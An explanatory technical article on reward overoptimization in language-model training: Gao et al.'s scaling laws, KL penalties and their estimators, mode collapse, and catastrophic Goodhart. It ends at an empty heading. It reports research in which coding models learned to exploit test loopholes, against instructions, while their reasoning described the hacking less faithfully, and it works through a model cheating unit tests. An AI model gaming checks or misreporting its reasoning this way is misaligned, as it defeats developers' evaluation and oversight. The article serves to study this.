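# Restoring forces against runaway optimization in machine learning: KL penalties, reward ensembles, satisficing and hard limits

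## What a restoring force is, and how overoptimization is measured

A restoring force pushes a system back toward its starting state and grows as the system moves away. The usual example is a spring, which pulls back with a force kx when stretched by a distance x, where k is its stiffness, so doubling the stretch doubles the pull. Most nuclear reactors have a similar built-in safeguard, because reactivity falls as the fuel heats up, which slows the chain reaction. In the RBMK reactors at Chernobyl, steam forming in the cooling water increased reactivity. According to the World Nuclear Association's *RBMK Reactors*, this effect, called a positive void coefficient, was large enough at the time of the accident to overwhelm the other feedbacks.

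Designers can rarely specify exactly what they want a machine learning system to do, so they train it to score well on something they can compute. Up to a point, this improves both the score and performance on the intended task. Further optimization often keeps raising the score while making the system worse at the task, which is a form of runaway. Proposed remedies include penalties for moving away from a known model, rewards reduced where they are uncertain, objectives that stop rewarding improvement beyond a sufficient level, and limits on steps, samples, compute or time. Some of these act like a spring, pulling the system back harder the further it moves, while a fixed limit has no effect until the system reaches it.

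### Training on a proxy reward

A language model's policy is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible responses to each prompt. In reinforcement learning, a program samples responses from the policy, gives each one a numerical score (the reward), and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more probable. It repeats this for hundreds or thousands of rounds, sampling from the updated policy each time. The reference policy is a frozen copy of the model, usually from just before this process, and corresponds to the spring's resting position.

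Because people cannot score millions of responses by hand, annotators compare pairs of responses, and designers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which of the two a person would prefer. Designers usually assume that a response with score r₁ is preferred to one with score r₀ with probability 1/(1 + exp(r₀ − r₁)), so a response that scores one point higher is preferred about 73% of the time. The reward model's score is the proxy reward, which training maximizes. The true reward is what the designers want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, defines a proxy as misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the true reward's ranking of outputs, a definition that must cover nearly every proxy used so far.

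A misspecified proxy can still be useful. A social media company wants people to find its feed worthwhile but measures engagement, which it can count, and at first the posts that hold attention may well be the better ones. An algorithm that pushes engagement hard raises it in other ways. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), for example, cites recommendation systems that promote emotionally extreme content. Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward through such a flaw without doing the intended task. Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls. A system can reward hack without overoptimizing if its real performance merely stops improving.

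### The gold-model experiment

Catching overoptimization as it happens requires the true reward at every stage of training, and collecting that many human judgments is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead used the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. The researchers used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized GPT-3 policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score, which the optimization never used.

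The experiments optimized the proxy reward in two ways. Best-of-n draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, without changing the model. Reinforcement learning, here with a standard algorithm called proximal policy optimization, trains the model to produce responses with higher proxy reward.

To put both on one scale, they measured how far the resulting policy had moved from the reference policy, using the KL divergence. This is the average, over responses y that the new policy produces, of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), where π(y) is the new policy's probability for y and π_ref(y) is the reference policy's. The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives a special case in which the new policy samples from the reference policy until it gets a response in some chosen subset, then returns that response. If the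 reference policy produces a response in the subset one time in a hundred, the KL divergence is log 100, about 4.6 nats.

Best-of-n does something close to this. It returns a response from roughly the top 1/n of the reference policy's output, so its KL divergence should be roughly log n. The exact calculation ranks responses by proxy reward on a scale u from 0 to 1. The best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹ on that scale, where a single draw has density 1. The average log-ratio is then log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u, and that average is −1/n. So

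KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula gives 0.19 nats for two samples, about 6 for a thousand, and about 10 for 60,000. It assumes that repeated samples are rare. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, proved that in general it is only an upper bound on the KL divergence. If the reference policy is a fair coin and heads is the better outcome, best-of-n can at most return heads every time, so the true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases.

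For small changes to a policy, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, much as the energy in a spring grows with the square of its stretch. Gao and colleagues therefore worked with d, the square root of the KL divergence, which corresponds to the stretch itself. With the reference policy's average gold score set to zero, they found that the gold score R followed

- for best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
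- for reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β are fitted to the data separately for each method and each proxy. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises and β how soon that rise ends. The literature also uses β for the KL penalty coefficient, which is a different quantity. The reinforcement learning runs behind these curves had a KL penalty of zero, so KL divergence was used only to measure how far the policy had moved from its starting point.

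### Where the curves peak

For best-of-n, the slope of the gold score is α − 2βd, so the score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). By d = α/β, the score is back to its starting value. This is twice the distance of the peak and four times its KL divergence.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β. Setting it to zero gives log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold score is βd. The score falls back to zero at e times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

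These examples use made-up coefficients to show the scale. For best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at d = 2, which is 4 nats or about 147 samples, with a gain of 1. At d = 3, or 9 nats, the gain falls to 0.75 and requires about 22,000 samples. Losing the whole gain takes 16 nats and 24 million samples. For reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d ≈ 2.72, or 7.4 nats, with a gain of 1.36, and the gain falls to zero near 55 nats. The number of samples makes best-of-n impractical long before the whole gain is lost, a built-in limit that reinforcement learning lacks.

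These are averages, and results for single prompts are much less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score among 10 samples was "A sponge" (proxy 0.23, gold 0.48). Among 100 samples, it was a sentence about a tornado (proxy 0.90, gold −0.34). Among 30,000, it was a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge.

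The evidence is stronger for the best-of-n formula than for the reinforcement learning one. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results when they later extended the experiment to 60,000. They chose the reinforcement learning formula by trying several forms and keeping the one that fitted and extrapolated best. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it must be wrong near that point.

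Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy would not by itself make the gold score fall. Selecting on the proxy would partly select for lucky noise, a version of the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction tends to be whoever overestimated the most. The proxy would overstate the improvement, but the gold score would keep climbing. If the noise and the true reward had equal variances, half of each gain in proxy reward would be real. Gao and colleagues mainly suspect that the decline comes from the reward model failing on unfamiliar outputs. They attribute the shortfall in α mostly to noise and the β term mostly to this kind of failure. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher well past the point where length helps. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) supports their explanation.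 When a proxy is wrong about the highest-scoring responses, performance can look acceptable at small KL divergence and then collapse as the divergence grows.

Larger proxies were more robust to optimization, with β shrinking smoothly as they grew. Training on more comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Policy size mattered surprisingly little. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a better position and gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

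### Why equal KL is not equal optimization

A KL divergence of 6 nats reflects different amounts of optimization under different methods. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score rose and then fell at much higher KL divergences with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n. Best-of-n only picks among responses the reference policy already gives, and its KL divergence grows with log n. Reinforcement learning builds each change on the one before, and without a penalty its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Much of that increase may have little to do with reward, because a policy can change its phrasing in ways that add KL divergence without changing the proxy or gold score.

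When the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. So a KL budget of 10 nats, for example, is hard to interpret without knowing the optimization method. OpenAI reported that in settings such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically got to about 10 nats before the true objective began to decline. That figure applies to those reward models and that training method, and can't be assumed to be a safe distance for others.

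The opposite case is more worrying when KL divergence is used to limit optimization, because a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding few nats. *Better Call Reward* (2026) may provide an example. Its model, trained to reason about legal questions, fell from 50% to 33% accuracy on 84 held-out questions between training steps 15 and 45, while its logged KL divergence stayed below 0.01. However, training software often logs KL per token, and if that was done here, the divergence over a 300-token answer would be about 2 nats by step 45. The sample is also small, with the drop amounting to 14 questions, so the result is suggestive at best.

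### Whether the curves still hold

The 2022 experiment used GPT-3 models, but its general pattern has held up well in later work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found consistent overoptimization across KL budgets in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. For best-of-n, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under fairly mild conditions, the expected true reward changes direction at most once as n grows. Rising and then falling is one of four possible shapes. The true reward could also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then recover. The proof covers selection among samples and some idealized policies, but not the path of an actual training run.

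Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, explain why the early gain grows with d. If the true reward under the reference policy follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then a policy at KL divergence K can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive number t, however good its proxy. The bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K), or about 1.41·σ·d. They also show that with M comparisons, the gain cannot exceed a quantity that grows like √log M. Once the KL budget passes roughly log M, the data contain no more information to guide further movement from the reference policy.

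Aouad and colleagues tested the data ceiling with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The height of the peak followed √log M closely, with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99 with noise-free labels. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted almost as well. Either way the returns are slow, since √log M rises by only 40% over a 500-fold increase in data. They fitted only the peaks, not the full curves, and reweighted samples from the reference policy instead of training a new one, so their results support the rise but give much less evidence about the fall.

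*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows the gold score falling in actual training. The proxy was a language model grading answers against a checklist, and a stronger model supplied the gold score. On medical questions, the gold score of an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the gold score dropped about 22 points from its peak. The paper plots scores against training steps rather than KL divergence, so the runs confirm the pattern but don't test the formula.

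In other runs, the gold score has not clearly fallen. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small policies with a KL penalty and calculated the unsupported share of the proxy gain, 1 − (gold gain)/(proxy gain). By the end of training, this share was between 41% and 66%, but the gold score had levelled off rather than collapsed, which they credit to the penalty. The policies were still plainly hacking. Those trained against one of the proxies invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in at least 97% of test questions, up from 83% and 95% before reinforcement learning.

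Retraining the proxy reward model between rounds of optimization reduces overoptimization, but with diminishing returns. Gao and colleagues calculated from their fitted curve that covering the same distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model each time, should add β·d·log k to the final gold score, so each additional round adds less. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* and found a similar pattern. Overoptimization decreased over the rounds, but most variants gained little after the third, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth.

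The evidence for the rise and the peak looks strong. The fall is common, but it depends on the proxy and on how the policy is constrained. The exact formulas are less trustworthy outside the setting that produced them.

### What to ask of a restoring force

Measuring how far a policy has moved does not restrain it. When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty, it affected the gold score much as stopping training earlier would have, so an obvious restoring force may help less than it seems to.

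A restoring force could measure the distance between two sets of output probabilities, the disagreement among several reward models, the gap to a target score, or the number of steps. None of these is the true reward, and each can fail in its own way.

How steeply a restoring force rises with distance matters because the incentive to move further does not fade by itself. In the 2022 experiments, the proxy score eventually grew roughly in proportion to the distance d, with no sign of levelling off. A force that stays weak at large distances may never balance that incentive.

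A restoring force does little if the optimizer can gain reward without moving the measure the force depends on. A KL penalty, for example, barely increases when a change raises the proxy reward but leaves the KL divergence nearly the same, just as a spring stretched along one axis barely resists a small push to the side.

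## The KL penalty: how it pulls a policy back and how much it helps

A KL penalty makes distance from the reference policy costly. Training maximizes the average proxy reward minus a charge for every nat of KL divergence:

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

Here r(y) is the proxy reward for a response y, and E is the average over the responses that the policy produces. The penalty coefficient β is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of KL divergence from the reference. At β = 0.1, a policy 10 nats from the reference scores better than the reference only if its average proxy reward is more than 1 unit higher.

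### The policy that training aims for

This objective has an exact solution. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), and r(y) equals β·log exp(r(y)/β), so both terms fit into a single average:

J(π) = −β·E[log(π(y) / (π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)))]

The values π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) do not add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing them by their sum, Z, gives a proper policy:

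π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z

In terms of π*, the objective becomes

J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π and π* are identical, so π* is the one best policy. The target of training with a KL penalty is therefore a distribution that the reference policy, the reward and β fix in advance. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum and concludes that every response the reference policy could produce keeps some probability under π*.

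### How slowly the resistance grows

Rearranging the solution shows how hard the penalty pulls on a single response:

β·log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) = r(y) − β·log Z

The left side is the resistance to making y more likely, and it grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio. Each doubling of a response's probability adds β·log 2, or about 0.07 units of reward at β = 0.1. To double the resistance, the policy has to square the ratio, for example from 100 to 10,000, whereas a spring's resistance doubles when it is stretched twice as far.

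Z cancels when two responses are compared, so if one has Δ more reward than the other, training multiplies the odds in its favour by exp(Δ/β). At β = 0.1, one extra unit of reward multiplies the odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so a response that began 1,000 times less likely than the other would end up 22 times more likely. On the usual reward scale, a one-point lead reflects only a 73% preference, which training would turn into near certainty. The same lead multiplies the odds by only 7.4 at β = 0.5, and by about 5 × 10²¹ at β = 0.02. Multiplying all rewards by 5 has the same effect as dividing β by 5, so a value of β means little without the scale of the reward.

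For the policy as a whole, the penalty eventually outgrows the gain in proxy score. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the proxy score grew roughly in proportion to d, the square root of the KL divergence, while the penalty grows with d². If the proxy score rises by c for each unit of d, training should settle near d = c/(2β). With c = 1, the policy settles at d = 2, or 4 nats, when β is 0.25, and at d = 25, or 625 nats, when β is 0.02. Halving β quadruples the KL divergence at which the policy settles. This formula doesn't take the true reward into account, so the policy may settle far from the point where the true reward peaks.

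### A worked case of cheating

Suppose a coding model receives a reward of 1 when its program passes a set of tests and 0 otherwise. The problems are too hard for it to solve honestly, but the reference policy games the tests once in 1,000 tries. A policy that always cheats, choosing among cheats in the same proportions as the reference policy, has a KL divergence of log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. At β = 0.02, the penalty is 0.14 units of reward, while cheating every time raises the average reward by almost a full unit. Under the exact formula, the optimal policy doesn't cheat only about once in 5 × 10¹⁸ tries.

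Making the cheat rarer barely helps. If the reference policy cheated once in a million tries, the penalty for always cheating would be 0.28, and at once in a billion it would be 0.41. To hold cheating down to half of all tries in the original example, β would have to be about 0.145. A β that high would also suppress useful discoveries, because switching to an honest solution that the reference policy finds once in 1,000 tries adds the same 6.9 nats of KL divergence.

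The penalty is more useful when honest solutions are available. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem honestly 10% of the time and cheats 0.1% of the time. Both kinds of response earn a reward of 1, so the penalty leaves the odds between them at 100 to 1, and the best policy passes nearly every time while cheating only about 1% of the time. Without a penalty, every mixture of honest and dishonest passes scores equally well. A penalty of any size favours the mixture with the reference policy's odds, provided that training reaches the optimum.

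### From whole responses to tokens

There are too many possible responses to compute the KL divergence exactly, so training programs estimate it from samples. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The log-ratio for a response is therefore the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. The program runs each sampled response through both the policy and the reference policy, computes log(π/π_ref) for each token, and adds the results. The average of these sums approaches the true KL divergence as the number of samples grows.

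Small changes add up under this scheme. If each of 300 tokens becomes 2% more likely, the response's penalty is 5.9 nats, nearly as much as for one token that goes from a probability of 1 in 1,000 to near certainty. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026), a theoretical paper on how reasoning models learn to check their own work, separates a model's brief decisions, such as whether to revise an answer, from the text it writes between them. It argues that the penalty on this text grows with its length, while the penalty on a decision does not, so reinforcement learning can change decisions much more freely. A decision to cheat may well take only a few tokens too, but the paper does not test that case.

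Developers apply the penalty in one of two places. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the traditional method subtracts it from the reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), now common for training reasoning models, adds it to the loss, the quantity that training directly minimizes. GRPO draws several responses to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the group average. In its original form, it also divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes how strongly a given β restrains the policy. If 1 response in 16 passes, the standard deviation is about 0.24, so a β of 0.02 restrains the policy only as much as a β of 0.005 would without the division.

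Because a good β is hard to guess, some training programs adjust it to hold the KL divergence near a target. In a 2019 scheme used by OpenAI researchers, the program calculates the relative error, (KL − target)/target, after each batch, limits it to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplies β by 1 plus a tenth of the result. When the policy is well past the target, β grows by 2% per batch and takes 35 batches to double, so a policy that moves quickly can overshoot for a while. The designer still has to choose the target. In the cheating example, any target above 6.9 nats allows a policy that always cheats.

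### Estimators that pull in the wrong direction

An estimate of the KL divergence can be right on average and still push the policy the wrong way. Training follows the gradient of the penalty, the direction in which it changes fastest, and differentiating the estimate can give a biased gradient. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) studied two common estimators. Writing ρ for π_ref/π at a given token, K1 is −log ρ, the plain log-ratio, and K3 is ρ − 1 − log ρ. Both average to the KL divergence. Many developers prefer K3 because it is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample.

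The researchers tried each estimator in the reward and in the loss, training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics with β between 0.05 and 1.

| Estimator | Where it enters | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| K3 | Reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| K3 | Loss | That of a different divergence | Stable |

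The entry for K1 in the loss is zero because the program differentiates the log-ratio of each sampled token but leaves out the policy's effect on which tokens are sampled. The resulting gradient averages to zero, so the penalty adds only noise, and even a twentyfold increase in β would not pull the policy toward the reference.

K3 in the loss, the usual choice with GRPO, does pull the policy back, but its gradient is that of the KL divergence with the two policies swapped, KL(π_ref‖π), computed token by token. This divergence rises steeply when the policy stops doing something the reference policy often did. If the decision to cheat in the worked example were a single token, the best policy at β = 0.02 would cheat about 98% of the time instead of practically always, so the penalty would still be far too weak to prevent the cheating.

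Putting K1 in the reward produced the best models. At β = 0.05, its average relative improvement over putting K3 in the loss was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama. In both stable setups, accuracy fell as β rose. These experiments based the reward on a check against the correct answer, so they show how to implement the penalty properly but give little evidence on whether it prevents overoptimization.

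The penalty had a clearer benefit in asynchronous training, where the policy learns from responses that its older versions generated. This training is faster but less stable. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on number puzzles, using responses generated 5, 10 or 20 updates earlier. Runs without a penalty became unstable, while runs with a β of just 0.005 stayed stable, whether they used K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss.

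DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open models, changed its estimator for a related reason. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), K3 in the loss gives huge weights to tokens that the policy has made much less likely than they were under the reference policy. If a token's probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.005, ρ is 100, and a single sample of that token can dominate an update. DeepSeek multiplies K3 by π/π_old, where π_old is the version of the policy that generated the response. In the gradient of this product, the ρ terms cancel and leave a weight proportional to log(π/π_ref), the same pull that K1 gives in the reward. The size of the weight in the example drops from about 100 to 4.6.

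### What the penalty does to the true reward

A correctly computed penalty may still fail to protect the true reward. Gao and colleagues tested this by varying the penalty across runs, using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL divergence, the penalized policies had higher proxy scores but the same gold scores. With the penalty, the gold score levelled off sooner but followed the same curve, so the effect resembled early stopping.

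The penalty widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores and left the proxy's errors in place, probably because it discourages drift unrelated to reward, so more of the policy's remaining movement raises the proxy score.

Gao and colleagues warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings a designer chooses before training. Their comparison runs were also indirectly restrained, because proximal policy optimization limits how far each update can move the policy from a recent version of itself, which slows its movement away from the starting point. This restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, and the researchers did not know why. The experiment is strong evidence that a KL penalty can amount to early stopping, but much weaker evidence that it always does.

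More recent tests mostly show that the penalty delays collapse. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning* (2026), the proxy reward was the model's own certainty about its answer, which a model can raise without getting better at programming. A β of 0.005 slowed the growth of certainty and the loss of varied, longer responses in models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, but only moderated the collapse. *PrAg-PO* (2026) tried a stronger penalty, with a β of 0.04, in long runs on mathematics and found that it delayed collapse but substantially reduced accuracy. That paper was promoting a rival method, which varies the wording of prompts, so its authors had little reason to search for the best β.

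A fixed β may also be a poor choice. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that lowering β in stages worked better, and that moving the reference policy worked better still.

### Coding models that hacked anyway

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, ran an experiment similar to the worked example. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters on programming problems whose tests had three known loopholes. They described the loopholes in the prompt and asked the models not to use them. The models could solve fewer than 2% of the problems without a loophole, so using one was by far the easiest way to earn the reward.

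The researchers set β to 0, 0.005 or 0.02, and all four models learned to reward hack at most of these values. In a wider set of runs with the 32-billion-parameter model, which included a β of 0.1, lower values generally led to faster and more consistent hacking. In one run the model learned to hack and later stopped, but in other runs hacking collapsed and then came back more robustly, so its disappearance is weak evidence that it won't return.

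The models' knowledge of the loopholes seems to have mattered at least as much as the penalty. In another set of runs, the researchers removed the descriptions from the prompts and instead trained the models beforehand on documents about the loopholes. The two models from the Allen Institute for AI still learned to hack, but the two from OpenAI did not, even with no KL penalty (β = 0).

In a later analysis of similar runs, UK AISI estimated that a β of 0.02 made the KL term only about 2–3% of the total loss, which fits these results. The same work, with more random seeds and a second model family, found that the penalty also made the models' written reasoning describe the hacking less faithfully. The setup was artificial, with loopholes that worked on every problem and a prompt that pointed them out. It therefore cannot show how often a penalty of this size would fail in ordinary training,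 but it does show that a model can learn to hack with the penalty in place.

### Who still uses it

Many developers have dropped the penalty for verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check such as a unit test or a known answer. An influential early example was *DAPO* (2025), a training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. The paper argues that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it started, so it makes no sense to hold it close. To avoid reward hacking, DAPO also replaces the reward model with a check of the final answer. It scored 50% on a mathematics competition, compared with 30% for ordinary GRPO, but the paper attributes this gain to other changes and does not isolate the effect of removing the penalty. DAPO still limits how much each update can change a token's probability.

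Two months later, Xiaomi made a bolder claim in *MiMo* (2025), that removing the KL loss released the model's full potential without making training less stable. The Allen Institute for AI also removed it in *Olmo 3* (2025), calling this common practice and citing DAPO and GLM-4.5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The institute wanted the policy to update more freely, and reported that this did not lead to overoptimization or instability. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics problems, was trained without the KL loss only because its developers' two graphics processors did not have enough memory for both the policy and the reference policy.

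DeepSeek kept the penalty in *DeepSeek-V3.2* but varied its strength by domain, and found that a weak penalty, or none, could work better for mathematics. On general tasks, another model graded the answers against a checklist. Such a grader is easier to exploit than a comparison with a known answer, which may be one reason to keep some penalty there, although the report does not make that argument. UK AISI lists DeepSeek and Kimi, another Chinese model family, among those still trained with a KL term or something close to it, and notes that a penalty can help keep a model's writing legible. The leading closed developers do not disclose whether they use one.

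The case for dropping the penalty depends on how good the check is. If only correct work can pass, a policy that moves 100 nats to pass more often has done what its designers wanted. But a check with a loophole is still a proxy, as the coding runs showed, and a reward can be "verifiable" because a program computes it and still measure the wrong thing. A β as small as the ones in those runs would have given little protection, though, so developers who removed the penalty probably lost less safety than the change might suggest.

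### The cost in diversity

Reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a policy on a few kinds of response, which is called mode collapse. Developers have often relied on the KL penalty to keep a model's answers varied. But GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (ICLR 2026) showed in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* that under common versions of the penalized objective, the optimal policy π* is itself concentrated, so even a perfect optimizer would lose diversity.

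One cause is the exponential in the formula for π*. With β = 0.001, which the researchers give as an example of weak regularization, a reward difference of 0.01 multiplies the odds of one response over another by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The best-scoring response then crowds out others that score almost as well.

Equal rewards cause a different problem. If two correct proofs both earn a reward of 1, and the reference policy produces the familiar one 100 times as often as the unusual one, the optimal policy keeps that ratio at every value of β. Lowering β only makes wrong answers rarer.

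This result and the corollary that every response keeps some probability are both correct, although they seem to contradict each other. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* presents the corollary as a guarantee against mode collapse, but in the cheating example honest behaviour keeps a probability of only about 1 in 5 × 10¹⁸, so no one would ever see it.

Removing the KL penalty does not keep a model's answers diverse. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proved that in a simple model with several correct answers, GRPO without a KL penalty eventually produces only one of them. One answer gets ahead early by chance, and training then reinforces its lead. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) likewise found that diversity kept falling without a penalty. With one, the model kept some of its diversity but lost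 some accuracy on the training problems, a tradeoff that helped overall only if the starting model was already fairly capable. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to maximizing average reward. A KL penalty opposes this pressure without removing it, and does so only with careful tuning.

GX-Chen and colleagues changed the reward instead, as described on their project page, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026). Their method gives good responses that the reference policy rarely produces just enough extra reward to make all good responses equally likely under π*. For the two proofs at β = 0.1, the unusual one would need an extra reward of 0.1 × log 100, about 0.46. In tests on language models and on a model that designs molecules, the method increased diversity without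 reducing quality.

The method counts any response with a high proxy reward as good, including a successful cheat. Earlier, with honest solutions 100 times as common as cheats, the pull toward the reference policy kept cheating to about 1% of tries. Equalizing the probabilities of high-reward responses would remove that protection and could make a rare cheat as likely as a common honest solution. GX-Chen and colleagues' results do not address this risk, which would depend on how many cheats get a high proxy reward.

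## When the KL penalty stops holding

Two papers from 2024 prove that a policy can have a small KL divergence from its reference policy and still be much less safe. In one, rewards are occasionally enormous, and a policy can collect them by departing from the reference so rarely that the KL divergence stays small. In the other, the reference policy imitates trusted people but assigns some probability to actions they would never take, and an optimizer can make those actions common.

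### Rare responses with enormous rewards

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. Its result depends on how quickly large errors become rare under the reference policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that this probability multiplied by exp(sx) grows without limit as x increases, for every positive s. A normal distribution is light-tailed, and a draw lands more than 10 standard deviations above its mean only about once in 10²³ tries. Wealth and financial returns are common examples of heavy tails.

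Suppose that under the reference policy, the proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t², for every t above 1. The average reward is then 2, and the responses that exceed t average 2t. Now take a policy that exceeds t with probability 10/t and otherwise keeps the reference policy's proportions. The extreme responses contribute (10/t) × 2t = 20 to its average reward, whatever the value of t. With p = 10/t and q = 1/t², its KL divergence is

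KL = p·log(p/q) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The last column of the table applies the bound from Aouad and colleagues, σ√(2K), to a normally distributed reward with a standard deviation of 1.

| t | Responses above t | Gain in average reward | KL divergence (nats) | Largest gain if rewards were normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 | about 20 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | about 20 | 0.08 | 0.4 |
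| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 20 | 0.00015 | 0.02 |

The gain stays the same while the penalty shrinks toward zero. Even at β = 1,000, the penalty for the policy in the last row would be only 0.15, compared with a gain of 20. Replacing the 10 with a larger number can make the gain arbitrarily large, and a high enough t still makes the KL divergence negligible. Kwa and colleagues prove that the same is true of every heavy-tailed distribution with a finite average. The KL-penalized objective therefore has no maximum. In the formula for the optimal policy π*, the sum Z is infinite at every value of β.

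The result carries over from numbers to text because writing a token simply adds it to the response, and the reward depends only on the finished response. Multiplying the probability of every response scoring above t by the same factor gives exactly the KL divergence above. A language model can produce that distribution by adjusting the probability of each token given the ones before it.

If the true reward V is light-tailed, its average can rise only by an amount that shrinks to zero along with the KL divergence, so nearly all of the 20 must be error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. If V is heavy-tailed too, its average could rise or fall by any amount even when the KL divergence is small.

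### Whether training would find such a policy

These theorems show that bad policies exist within any KL budget, but a training program still has to find one. In the example, the reference policy scores above 1,000,000 once in 10¹² samples, far more than any training run would draw. Kwa and colleagues think it is more likely that the proxy reward and the KL divergence would both keep growing, which might let the true reward grow as well.

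They are more pessimistic about training that holds the KL divergence near a target by adjusting β. Suppose a policy can change the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it reward hacks and how extreme its hacks are. Making the hacks more extreme raises the proxy reward but uses up some of the KL budget, so the policy has to reduce its divergence elsewhere. Once the extreme rewards are large, hacking less often would lower the proxy reward a lot, while giving worse ordinary answers would lower it only a little. The argument is informal, but it suggests that a fixed budget could push the true reward back toward its starting value.

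A policy like the one in the last row of the table would also be hard to recognize from its output, since 99,999 responses in 100,000 would look normal. A commenter on an earlier forum version, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, objected that training would have to encounter the extreme rewards, and that rewards large enough to change the policy would be easy to spot as outliers. The post had called the failure impossible to tell from normal behaviour, and was revised in response to say "difficult". The remaining worry was about future training methods whose intermediate steps people cannot inspect. The objection seems right for current methods, and logging the largest rewards in each batch is an easy precaution.

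### Light-tailed errors

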